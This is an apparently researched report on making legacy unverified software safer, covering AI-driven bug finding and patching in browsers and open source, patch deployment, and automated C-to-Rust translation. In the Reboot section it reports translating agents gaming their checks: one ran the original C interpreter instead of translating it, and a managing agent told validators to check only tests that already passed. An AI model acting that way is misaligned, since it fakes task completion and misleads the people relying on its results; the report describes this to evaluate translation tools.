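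Models have improved a great deal since then, but owners still have to test the new program against the old one and find a safe time to switch. Some federal systems still in use in November 2026 dated from the time of the moon landing, according to *Old government tech poses cybersecurity risks, warns GAO official* (Siefken and Fadel, 2026).

### Rough retirement rates

The yearly rates for equipment below are one divided by the service life, which assumes that the amount in use stays steady. For core federal systems, the upper figure of 6% is based on the three of ten projects that were completed. The lower figure of 2% assumes that such systems typically last about 41 years, the median age on GAO's 2025 list.

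| Sector | Assumed basis | Retired each year | Years until half is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core federal systems | GAO's 2019 and 2025 lists | 2–6% | 12–35 |
| Industrial controllers | Service life of 10–20 years | 5–10% | 7–14 |
| Medical devices | Service life of 10–30 years | 3–10% | 7–23 |
| Avionics | Service life of 25–30 years | 3–4% | 17–23 |

The federal range is the least certain. GAO did not pick its ten systems at random, and even if it had, three completions would be statistically compatible with a rate of about 1% to 19% a year. The selection could bias the estimate in either direction, since the worst systems get the most attention but are also the hardest to replace. The count also stops in February 2025, before AI could have made much difference.

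Equipment replacement rates probably overstate how quickly software is replaced. When a hospital replaces an infusion pump, the new model may well run an updated version of the same C code, in which case most of the unverified software stays in use.

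## Finding and patching bugs automatically

Most unverified software will stay in use for years, so repairing it in place is the cheapest way to make it safer. A patch usually changes only a few lines, which spares owners most of the cost of switching to a new product. Finding bugs used to require scarce experts, but AI models now find them faster than people can fix them.

A patched program is still unverified, so patching doesn't increase the retrofit rate in the race model. It can reduce the harm that unverified software does while it stays in use, but how much depends largely on whether the bugs ever run out.

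### From suspected fault to installed patch

To find the bug in the mistyped version of the earlier `get` function, which uses `i <= n` as its bounds check, an automated system first has to look in the file that contains it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes giving each copy of a model one source file, telling it that the file contains a bug, and asking for a test case that triggers it. Engineers choose the files using their own judgement and some automated signals, so this method doesn't find bugs in files that nobody picks.

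One way to find bugs is fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to see which make it fail. A fuzzer doesn't need to understand the code, but here it would have to try i = n exactly. A language model can read the code and notice the `<=`, but it may also report bugs that don't exist. Mozilla's early experiments with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced too many false alarms to be practical.

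Newer systems make the model reproduce the fault by running the program. For `get`, the model could use a ten-item array and i = 10, with a sanitizer (a testing tool that stops the program at an illegal memory access) switched on. This catches bugs the model made up, much as a proof checker catches invalid proofs, but failing to reproduce a bug doesn't prove there isn't one. Reproducing bugs also saves maintainers' time. Early in 2026 Anthropic sent Mozilla bug reports with minimal test cases, and engineers began adding fixes within hours, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*.

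The next step is to write a patch. The correct one changes `<=` to `<`. A bad one might return −1 whenever i is 10, which stops the reported crash and passes every test that uses a ten-item array. But with eleven items, the function still reads out of bounds at i = 11 and now gives the wrong answer at i = 10. According to Chrome Unboxed, Google tries to catch such patches for its Chrome browser by having one agent write several candidate fixes and another criticise them, then running newly written tests before a human reviews the result.

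The project's maintainers then have to accept the patch and release it, and users have to install it. Both steps can take much longer than finding the bug.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of the whole process, apart from installing the patches, was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA and its health counterpart ARPA-H. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real C and Java projects, including the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, most of them newly written so that the models couldn't have seen them in training. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits. A patch earned up to six points and a demonstration of a bug up to two, with fewer points for late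 entries.

Together the teams found 54 of the 63 planted bugs (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The average patch took 45 minutes. They also found 18 real bugs that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for them. Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25 real bugs, 12 of them patched (*SoK*, 2026).

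DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the widely repeated figure of $152 per task as the cost of each successful submission, not of each fixed bug. A submission could be a demonstration of a bug or a verdict on somebody else's bug report. The seven teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each planted bug that at least one of them patched. A single team would need less per bug, because the teams often repeated one another's work.

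Zhang and colleagues also tested simpler tools on the same bugs. In laboratory conditions, an ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 (30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java). The teams' systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, mainly because language models could infer what kind of input the code expected. Many of the systems' failures had mundane causes. The systems that came second and third stopped working partway through the contest. Building Wireshark exhausted some systems' disks or memory. One bug crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tried it once discarded a valid finding.

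Patches were the weakest part. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple agents, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a working demonstration of each bug. Human reviewers then rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's, although all of these had passed the automatic checks. Some patches put a fixed limit on an endless loop without fixing its cause. Another prevented a crash but gave an image the wrong colours along its edges. Using the model cost $341, and the manual checking took two person-weeks.

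Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and current models presumably write better patches. But passing the tests still isn't enough to show that a patch is correct, so a person has to read each one, which is slow.

After the final, DARPA paid the teams to look for bugs in important real software. By March 2026 they had found 83, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### What AI found in two browsers

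AI companies have their own programmes for finding and patching bugs. In 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an agent that looks for vulnerabilities, found bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code. In October 2025 Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, which writes patches, and OpenAI announced Aardvark, which looks for flaws and proposes fixes. OpenAI changed Aardvark's name to Codex Security in March 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability.

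Mozilla has published some of the most detailed results. Through 2025 it fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox, and in April 2026 it fixed 423. Mythos found 271 of them, all fixed in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third with Mythos, a third with other models and a third with older methods such as fuzzing. One of the bugs it described was 20 years old.

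Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, meaning that an ordinary action such as visiting a web page could trigger the bug and cause a dangerous kind of fault. Mozilla doesn't usually check whether an attacker could exploit such a bug, so some of the 180 may not offer a way to take over a computer.

Chrome versions 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes one bug, found early in the year, that had been in the browser for more than 13 years. Google (2026) lists another 327 fixes in Chrome 152, released in August.

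The finds have continued into the autumn. Firefox 159, released in October, had 167 security fixes, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). In November, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities and suggested fixes for them, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

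All this takes a lot of work. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's spring effort. By November the Firefox team was spending 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026).

### Overloaded maintainers

Mozilla and Google employ engineers who can drop other work to handle bug reports, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and Glasswing has produced far more reports than they can handle. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026). A post on the security mailing list Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's public tally for that day. Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's records again nearly five months after the launch, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts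 Are Starting to Trickle In*.

| | 22 May 2026 | Nearly five months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,550 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 202 or 421 |

The last cell has two numbers because Anthropic listed 202 fixes among its individual findings but gave a total of 421 on its dashboard. Maintainers had fixed between 8% and 17% of the bugs reported to them, and Anthropic had yet to report nine-tenths of what the model had found. In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of fixes partly to the 90 days that researchers usually allow for a fix before publishing a bug. By the time of Garrity's count, that period had run out for all the reports made in May.

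Maintainers were already receiving many worthless AI-written reports, and several asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious bugs found by Mythos took an average of two weeks to patch. Companies fixing their own code moved faster, using a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

The quality of the reports is disputed. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated serious. They confirmed 91% as real, but only 62% as both real and serious. Garrity doubts the 91% figure because Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, more than the 202 listed as fixed. But withdrawing a report is quicker than fixing a bug, so an early count makes the model look worse than it is. The severity ratings look harder to defend. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the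 maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Of the five vulnerabilities reported in curl, one was real, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

The security writer Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and criticised Anthropic for not releasing details. The mismatched totals that Garrity found partly support his suspicion, but Mozilla's and Google's own counts leave little doubt that AI is finding real bugs at an unprecedented rate.

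### Getting patches onto machines

A patch can briefly make users less safe. Chrome and Firefox are open source, so anyone can read a fix and work out which bug it repairs before most users have installed it. Google calls the delay between a fix becoming public and reaching users the patch gap. It averaged about 35 days before 2020, according to TweakTown's *Google gets serious about making its Chrome browser more secure*. By July 2026 Google was issuing security updates weekly and testing a twice-weekly schedule. Mozilla sped up Firefox's releases in September (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*).

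Browser makers have good reason to release fixes quickly, because AI models are shortening the time it takes to turn a published patch into a working attack. Mozilla has seen signs that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 can do this for Firefox, according to *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026). Android Authority points out that even a quick release doesn't help users who put off restarting the browser. Google is therefore working on ways to patch Chrome while it runs.

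Elsewhere, patches are installed much more slowly. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix known, actively exploited flaws in internet-facing equipment such as firewalls, and fully fixed only about 54% of them during the year.

One 2026 case shows how many people a patch may have to pass through. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker make a fake bank website look genuine. The library had a fix by May, but its developers can't update a router or a factory sensor that somebody else built. The manufacturer has to put the corrected library into new firmware (the software built into a device), and the owner has to install it. Unsupported devices will probably never get the fix.

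Installing every patch immediately is risky too. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly warned in November 2026 that the large number of vulnerabilities discovered by AI could cause more outages if companies handle them badly. A hospital has good reason to test each patch before installing it, but its testing routine was designed for far fewer patches.

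### Do the bugs run out?

In a 2014 speech, the security researcher Dan Geer asked whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one vulnerability removes a noticeable share of an attacker's options if the program has twenty, but it is hardly worth the effort if the program has twenty thousand, because the attacker will use another. Geer wanted the US government to buy every vulnerability on the market and publish it, and he acknowledged that this made sense only if vulnerabilities were sparse.

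The evidence was already contested. In 2004 Eric Rescorla examined public records of vulnerabilities in several widely used programs, found no clear sign that discoveries slowed as the programs aged, and argued that announcing vulnerabilities might therefore do more harm than good, since it tells attackers about bugs they might never have found. Two years later Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security. Reports of vulnerabilities in its oldest code did decline, but slowly. Half of those vulnerabilities took at least 2.6 years to be found.

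Both studies counted reported bugs, which can be misleading because the count depends on how hard people look and what tools they have. Experts had reviewed and fuzzed Firefox for years, and a steady 20 to 30 fixes a month could have suggested that few bugs were left. Then a better tool found more than ten times as many, showing that bugs were fairly dense even though they had seemed sparse with the older tools.

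That is little evidence of how many bugs remain. If Mozilla repeated the same search with the same model and found fewer bugs each time, that would be good evidence that the bugs were running out. Its published totals can't provide that evidence because the models and the effort kept changing. Braun and Kerschbaumer add that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds internally, instead of grouping many together as it used to, so counts of advisories can't be compared over time either.

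Another way to estimate the total number of bugs is to see how often independent searchers find the same ones. If one team finds 100 bugs, another finds 80, and 40 are on both lists, the second team has found 40% of the first team's bugs. If it also found 40% of all bugs, there are about 200 in total. With only four bugs in common, the estimate would be 2,000. Searchers do find the same bugs in practice. Garrity found that 18 Glasswing bugs had been patched before Anthropic reported them. But AI models with similar training may find and miss the same bugs, which would make the estimate too low.

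New code also brings new bugs. As an invented example, suppose a program has 2,000 vulnerabilities, and each month its developers add 20 and find and fix a share f of the total. The number eventually settles at 20/f, when fixes balance new bugs. If f is 2%, it settles at 1,000, and about 1,790 remain after a year. If f is 20%, it settles at 100, and about 230 remain after a year. Fixing a tenfold larger share each month therefore cuts the eventual number tenfold, but the total reaches zero only if developers stop adding bugs.

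Checking new code before release reduces the number of bugs it adds. Big Sleep and CodeMender stopped more than 20 Chrome vulnerabilities from reaching users in one month, according to Android Enterprise Community. Mozilla plans to scan its own code changes the same way.

### Whether patching can win

Galois, a formal-methods company, thinks defenders will lose if they rely on finding and patching bugs. Its *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that Mozilla's 423 fixes should frighten people, because attackers can use the same kind of model and need only one exploitable bug that defenders missed. Galois would rather prove that critical parts of software, such as the code that isolates programs from one another, have no bugs of a given kind.

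Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, gives the best reply. Attackers willing to spend millions on human experts used to be able to find kinds of bug that automated tools missed. Holley says in *Mozilla Used Anthropic’s Mythos to Find and Fix 271 Bugs in Firefox* that the new tools cover, "as far as we can tell, the full space of vulnerability-inducing bugs". If he is right, defenders can run the tools on code before releasing it and leave attackers little to find. Firefox also runs each website's code in a sandbox, a confined process with few privileges, so an attacker usually has to combine several bugs rather than find just one.

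Holley's claim is an unproven judgement about what the tools can find. In May Mozilla said it hadn't yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs, and GPT-6 Cyber has since found 81 more. Still, the reply is fairly convincing for Firefox and Chrome, whose developers have money, staff and a quick way to update hundreds of millions of machines. It is much weaker for an infusion pump that gets a software update once a year, if at all. A verified component would also have to be installed on the pump, but it wouldn't need a new update each time a better model came out, at least for the kinds of bug its proof rules out.

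Even supporters of verification see a place for bug-hunting. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in a computing magazine, calls endless patching Sisyphean but concedes that fuzzing is often more efficient than proof late in a product's life. Some attacks get past both fuzzing and proof. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) describes a week of breaches in which the code worked as written, but its developers had trusted the wrong supplier or granted too much access. The company, which sells verification, says writing a specification makes such assumptions explicit. That seems plausible, but only if the writer thinks to include them.

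Developers can also remove a whole class of bugs without proving the entire program correct. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript builds objects. Mozilla froze the prototypes in the browser's privileged process by default instead of fixing each case. In Mozilla's logs from 2026, AI models tried this attack many times and failed. Google's long-term plan for Chrome's memory faults is similar but requires far more work, since it means moving from C++ to memory-safe languages such as Rust.

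## Translating C code into Rust

Translating a C program into safe Rust removes nearly all of its memory faults at once, while patching removes them one at a time. Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, cites an industry estimate that translating a billion lines by hand would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. Language models can now write a first version for a few cents a line, so the hard part is checking whether the new program behaves like the old one.

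### What the Rust compiler checks

Every value in Rust has one owner, usually a variable, and the program frees the value's memory when that owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference. At any moment the compiler allows either one reference that can change the value or any number of references that can only read it, and no reference may outlast the value. These rules stop a program from using memory it has already freed. Rust also adds a bounds check wherever the compiler can't show that an array position is valid.

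This C function swaps two integers:

```c
void swap(int *a, int *b) {
    int t = *a;
    *a = *b;
    *b = t;
}
```

Here `a` and `b` are pointers, which hold memory addresses, and `*a` means the integer stored at address a. C lets a caller pass any address, including one whose memory the program has already freed. A line-by-line translation into Rust has the same weakness:

```rust
unsafe fn swap(a: *mut i32, b: *mut i32) {
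    let t = *a;
    *a = *b;
    *b = t;
}
```

The type `*mut i32` is a raw pointer, which works like a pointer in C. The compiler doesn't check where raw pointers lead, so it allows a program to follow them only in code marked `unsafe`. To get Rust's guarantee, the translator has to use references instead:

```rust
fn swap(a: &mut i32, b: &mut i32) {
    let t = *a;
    *a = *b;
    *b = t;
}
```

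Only the first line is different, but some calls that worked in C no longer compile. A C sorting routine might call `swap(&v[i], &v[j])` to exchange two items in an array. The Rust equivalent borrows the array `v` twice at once with permission to change it, and the compiler rejects this even when `i` and `j` differ, because it doesn't compare them. A Rust programmer would instead call the standard library function `v.swap(i, j)`. So making one function safe can mean rewriting the functions that call it, and in a large program these changes can spread through many files.

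A translator that converts one construct at a time can't reorganise a program like this, so it keeps the raw pointers. C2Rust, developed by the companies Immunant and Galois, is the best-known translator of this kind. Wallach shows it turning a three-line greeting program into more than 30 lines of Rust. *ORBIT* (2026), a paper about a newer translator, tested C2Rust on 24 programs. Fifteen of the translations compiled, and an average of 70% of their lines were unsafe.

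### How a modern translator works

*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's IDEAS, an open-source tool that uses a language model to translate C into Rust and ordinary software for nearly everything else.

The tool first splits the C program into functions, data structures and global variables. It sorts these so that each piece comes after the pieces it depends on, which puts `swap` before the sorting routine. Pieces that depend on one another in a circle stay together.

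The language model then translates one piece at a time. Its prompt contains the C code, the relevant Rust written so far and examples of how the rest of the C program uses that piece. The examples matter because a C declaration often leaves out essential information. For instance, a pointer of type `void *` can point to data of any type, and only the code that uses the pointer shows which type it is.

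Next the tool compiles the result with a line at the top of each file that forbids unsafe code. If the model used the unsafe version of `swap`, compilation fails and the tool prompts the model to try again.

A translated piece that compiles may still do the wrong thing, so IDEAS tests it inside the original C program. It writes a small wrapper that lets C code call the new Rust function, replaces the C function with the Rust one, and runs the tests on the hybrid. This is a form of differential testing, which means running two programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. If a test fails, the model retranslates the piece from scratch.

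The wrappers contain unsafe code because they accept raw pointers from C. Once the whole program is in Rust, its developers can delete the wrappers. But a library that other people's C programs call has to keep them to remain a drop-in replacement.

Other tools reduce unsafe code in a different order. C2SaferRust has a language model rewrite C2Rust's unsafe output in small sections. *Agentic C to Rust translation* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) describes ACTOR, which gives an AI agent the whole C project and a prompt of a few hundred words, and lets the agent choose its own method. In a second step, an agent writes tests that compare the Rust with the C and fixes any differences.

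### DARPA's TRACTOR programme

DARPA's TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust) funds much of this research. It aims to automate translation with the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer, according to DARPA's *TRACTOR*. DARPA announced the programme in July 2024, and six teams started work in June 2025. Intel is one of the teams, and Galois leads another with Immunant and two universities. A third team, of four universities, received $5 million, according to Barrett-Wilt's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025).

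MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the teams' tools, and *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes its method. The first set of small programs avoids the features of C that are hardest to express in safe Rust. The second includes some of them, such as memory that one function allocates and another frees. The benchmark also includes three larger projects. The largest, at around 100,000 lines, is a modified version of libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git. The laboratory measures correctness, safety, style and speed. It counts a translation as correct if its output matches the C program's on every test, though Okhravi and colleagues note that this does not prove the two programs equivalent.

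In the first evaluation, the teams translated an average of 82.2% of the small programs correctly. The best team managed 98.7% and the worst 48.0%, according to *ORBIT*. Wallach, who manages the programme, thought it was too early to name winners. In August 2026, Intel reported its own run on 80 projects from the second set, each with 150 to 3,000 lines. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, IDEAS produced translations that passed every test for 75 projects, or for 73 when the model got no feedback from tests.

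Test scores can be misleading if they don't measure safety. Schesch and Ernst report that ACTOR passed 325 of 338 TRACTOR test cases and C2Rust only 204. But 128 of the 338 cases are configurations of a single cryptographic library, SPHINCS+, and C2Rust failed all of them because of one inconsistency in the C code. Of the other 210, C2Rust passed 204 and ACTOR 197. C2Rust does well because it copies C's pointers, which is also why its output is so unsafe. Over the whole benchmark, 70% of its code was unsafe, compared with 50% of ACTOR's. The benchmark requires some unsafe code, since its libraries have to remain callable from C.

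### Translating larger programs

Intel also used IDEAS to translate libgit2 and its command-line tool, about 112,000 lines of C, into about 116,000 lines of Rust. Claude Opus 4.6 translated about 4,600 pieces at an average of 55 cents each, or roughly $2,500 in total. Intel left out the existing tests to see how much work a person would have to do to repair the translation.

The Rust version compiled, contained no unsafe code and ran `git help` correctly, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. In one place the translation compared two addresses instead of the data stored at them. In others the model had written empty placeholders for file operations, which the compiler accepted. A developer working with Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed these problems in eight hours, for about $6.50 in model fees. After that the official benchmark script ran without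 crashing and `git blame` gave exactly the right output on Git's own repository. This is encouraging, but these tests cover only a small part of what libgit2 does.

Reboot, a system built by researchers in Singapore and at Amazon, gives better evidence about correctness because its developers withheld some tests from it. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) used it to translate six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. Interpreters often handle untrusted code, so their memory faults are especially dangerous.

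Reboot first has agents remove features from the C program one at a time. For mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, the simplest version can do little more than print text. The agents translate that version into Rust, then add the removed features in sequence. They can test the whole program at every stage because each intermediate version runs by itself.

| Interpreter | Lines of C | Hours | AI cost | Secret tests passed |
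|---|---|---|---|---|
| awk | 6,332 | 36.0 | $714 | 79% |
| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 27.7 | $463 | 79% |
| wren | 8,325 | 46.2 | $950 | 92% |
| picoc | 8,486 | 46.2 | $971 | 70% |
| mujs | 17,090 | 44.8 | $958 | 75% |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | 90.5 | $1,782 | 62% |

All six Rust programs passed every test that the agents could see, but they failed 8% to 38% of the tests hidden from the agents. None contained unsafe code. The Rust programs were slower than the C versions, and for five of the six, the typical test took 28% to 51% longer. People had to intervene one to eleven times per program, for about five minutes each time.

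The agents sometimes cheated. When Wang and colleagues tried pocketpy without the feature-by-feature method, the translating agent produced a program that ran the original C interpreter instead of translating it. On a second attempt, the managing agent told the validators to check only the tests that already passed. Reboot used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is over a year old, and translations by newer models would probably pass more of the secret tests. But a perfect score on the visible tests would still be weak evidence of how many secret tests a translation passes.

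Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, is working with the University of Bristol on a translator. *Automating C to Rust translation* (2026) lists the problems they hope to solve, including how to divide a large project without losing context and how to tell a translation error from an ambiguity in the original program.

### Checking the Great Refactor's arithmetic

In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry propose a non-profit that would translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030 for about $100 million, or $1 a line. About 70% of the money would pay for staff, including 15 Rust engineers to validate translations. The five-year budget for AI is $5 million, or five cents a line.

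| | AI cost per line of C | Cost of 100 million lines |
|---|---|---|
| IDEAS on libgit2 | 2.3 cents | $2.3 million |
| Reboot on six interpreters | 8.2 cents | $8.2 million |
| Great Refactor budget | 5 cents | $5 million |

The AI budget therefore looks about right, especially as models keep getting cheaper. Validation is a bigger problem. Fifteen engineers each working 1,760 hours a year for five years would have 132,000 hours in total, and would need to approve about 760 lines an hour. Common advice for careful reviewers is to stay below about 500 lines an hour and not to review code all day.

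The engineers would have to rely mostly on tests, but good tests take time to write too. One of Reboot's developers spent 10 to 20 hours per program writing the secret tests, or 60 to 120 hours in total for 71,000 lines of C. At that rate, tests for 100 million lines would take 84,000 to 169,000 hours, which could leave the engineers no time to fix failures.

AI can also write the tests. Intel had Claude Mythos Preview write them for 68 small libraries, for an average of $13 per library. The tests exercised 88% of the branches in the C code on average and were as useful to the translator as tests written by experts. But none of the projects had more than 3,500 lines, and Arvinte and Cornelius don't assume that the method will work on millions of lines. Unless it does, the proposal's budget, which otherwise seems feasible, seems to cover far too few engineers.

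Bradley and Sastry expect the project to save $2 billion. They assume that a vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix, that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, and that each exploited one costs $4.8 million, so the average vulnerability costs $27,000. To save $2 billion, the translated code would have to contain about 74,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities, or 740 per million lines. This is plausible, because Google has estimated about 1,000 per million lines for Android's C and C++ code. The exploitation rate is much harder to check, and if it were 0.05%, the saving would be about $400 million.

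### What a translation guarantees

The compiler's guarantee against memory errors covers a whole program only if all the libraries it uses are also free of unsafe code. Even then, the guarantee depends on the compiler and the standard library being correct, and the standard library contains unsafe code.

Wang and colleagues tested how much this protects a real program. They put 20 known vulnerabilities back into mujs, translated it with Reboot and ran the original attacks on the result. Fourteen of the vulnerabilities were gone. In four others, the memory corruption was gone but the program could still fail in another way, usually by crashing. The last two remained, and both let an attacker crash mujs by making it call itself until it ran out of memory for the calls. A crash usually does much less harm than an attacker taking control, but it can still do some. Wallach traces a Cloudflare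 outage in November 2025 to a Rust program that stopped when it tried to use a value that wasn't there.

A faithful translation keeps the old program's logic errors. ACTOR's prompt includes an instruction not to fix bugs in the C code. This is sensible, because other programs may depend on the old behaviour, and a tester can't easily tell a deliberate correction from a translation mistake.

Translation can also introduce logic errors. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, re-tested published translations from eleven systems, including ACTOR and C2SaferRust, by running the C and Rust versions on newly generated inputs. Hassnain found faulty translations from all eleven systems, with 160 defects in total, 93 of which caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs. For example, the command `tail -c 3` should print the last three bytes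 of a file, but C2SaferRust's version printed the last three lines.

The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of those cases, the check had never compared the C and Rust programs on an input that would reveal the fault. Several of the systems are from 2024 and used much weaker models than today's, so these results probably overstate how often a current tool makes mistakes. But ACTOR is recent, and 36 of the 149 ACTOR translations that Hassnain tested had defects. About half of those defects involved reading numbers. C reads " 12", with a leading space, as the number 12, but Rust's standard function rejects it, so a translated program might reject a settings file that the original accepted.

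Hassnain's tests must have missed some faults too. To measure how well the tests detect faults, Hassnain planted bugs in working translations, and the tests caught between 20% and 91% of the bugs, depending on the system.

### Trying to prove equivalence

A proof of equivalence uses the C program as the specification, so nobody has to write one from scratch. But C has undefined behaviour, which means the language standard specifies no result for some operations, such as reading past the end of an array. Hassnain ignores inputs that trigger undefined behaviour, since any Rust result is then acceptable. MIT Lincoln Laboratory in principle expects the Rust to match whatever the compiled C program reliably does, although it currently leaves such inputs out of its automatic scoring. Anyone proving equivalence has to choose between these definitions of equivalence first.

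Even `swap` needs some care. The C version and the safe Rust version do the same thing when given two different valid addresses. But C also allows a caller to pass the same address twice, which leaves the value unchanged, and safe Rust forbids that call. The proof therefore also has to cover the callers.

A 2024 system called VERT used Kani, a model checker that examines every possible input up to some limit, to check equivalence. Hassnain looked at 90 translations that VERT had recorded as passing this check and found that Kani had never reached the step that compares the two programs. One of these was a function for hexagonal numbers, where the C code computes n(2n − 1) and the Rust computes n², so n = 3 gives 15 in C and 9 in Rust. Kani would have missed the error even if it had made the comparison, because VERT had limited n to 0 and 1, where the two formulas agree.

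Other systems use symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols that stand for any value instead of on particular values. RustAssure does this one function at a time, but it replaces some of the calls between functions with dummies, so it can't detect errors in what those calls pass on. Heimdall translates small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. These programs have to be short and always finish, which makes them much easier to analyse than a web server. Of the 34 translators that Hassnain surveyed, Heimdall is the only one whose developers tested their check on translations they knew to be wrong.

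Galois and its partners are building CLEAR, a tool that compares C and Rust programs after both have been compiled to LLVM, an intermediate language that C and Rust compilers share. This lets them use a single mathematical definition of LLVM instead of separate ones for C and Rust. CLEAR is also meant to handle programs that do several things at once, which are hard to test because their behaviour can vary from run to run. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes the tool as both testing and formal verification, so how much it will prove is uncertain.

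### Writing only new code in Rust

Google has taken a cheaper approach with Android, writing much of its new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages and leaving most of the old C and C++ in place. Bradley and Sastry note that memory-safety faults fell from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities over six years. In November 2025 Google reported that the share had dropped below 20% for the first time. By then it had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, and had fixed it before release.

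Google's explanation is that most vulnerabilities are in new code, because people gradually find and fix those in old code. In 2024, it estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. If so, rewriting old code does relatively little good and may introduce new logic errors. But the estimate is based on vulnerabilities discovered before AI models began finding very old bugs in browsers, so old code may be less safe than it seemed.

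In the race model, Google's approach of writing new code in Rust stops the stock of unsafe code from growing, but the stock then shrinks only as fast as owners retire old code. The approach suits a phone system that Google constantly revises. It would barely change an industrial controller, which gets hardly any new code.

The two approaches also work well together. Wallach would prioritize parsers, the parts of a program that read incoming data, and suggests that hand-written parsers may account for 80% of known vulnerabilities in C and C++. A developer could translate only the parsers and leave the rest of an old program alone. Some operating systems already include Rust replacements for individual C tools.

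### Who will review and maintain the new code

Wallach argues that TRACTOR will succeed only if it can persuade a team to abandon its old C code, which takes strong evidence. The team would trade code it knows, with decades of fixes, for thousands of lines nobody on the team wrote. Bradley and Sastry acknowledge that many maintainers don't know Rust well. They set aside $10 million for grants to open-source projects, plus money for five people to help with adoption.

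The translated code may be hard to maintain. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) found that no automatic method was consistently best. Human translations did better on the most important safety measures but still had substantial problems with readability and documentation. The study also found that Clippy, the standard tool for spotting poor Rust code, missed some critical problems in code that still looked like C.

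Reviewers also have to watch for code that only appears safe. Okhravi and colleagues describe a translation with a safe version of a function and an unsafe wrapper that was supposed to call it. The wrapper did all the work itself and never called the safe version.

People also make mistakes in translation. When researchers adapted the C tests of 100 projects into Rust for the CRUST-Bench benchmark, 13 of the test suites contained errors, according to Schesch and Ernst. So an automatic translation doesn't have to be perfect to be better than one made by hand.

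Some C code can't become safe Rust. Firmware often controls hardware directly, which requires unsafe code, and some chips have no Rust compiler. Regulated industries also need approved tools. Wallach notes that several vendors sell Rust compilers qualified for use in cars, but that approval for aircraft and railways is only planned.

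## Proving existing programs correct as they stand

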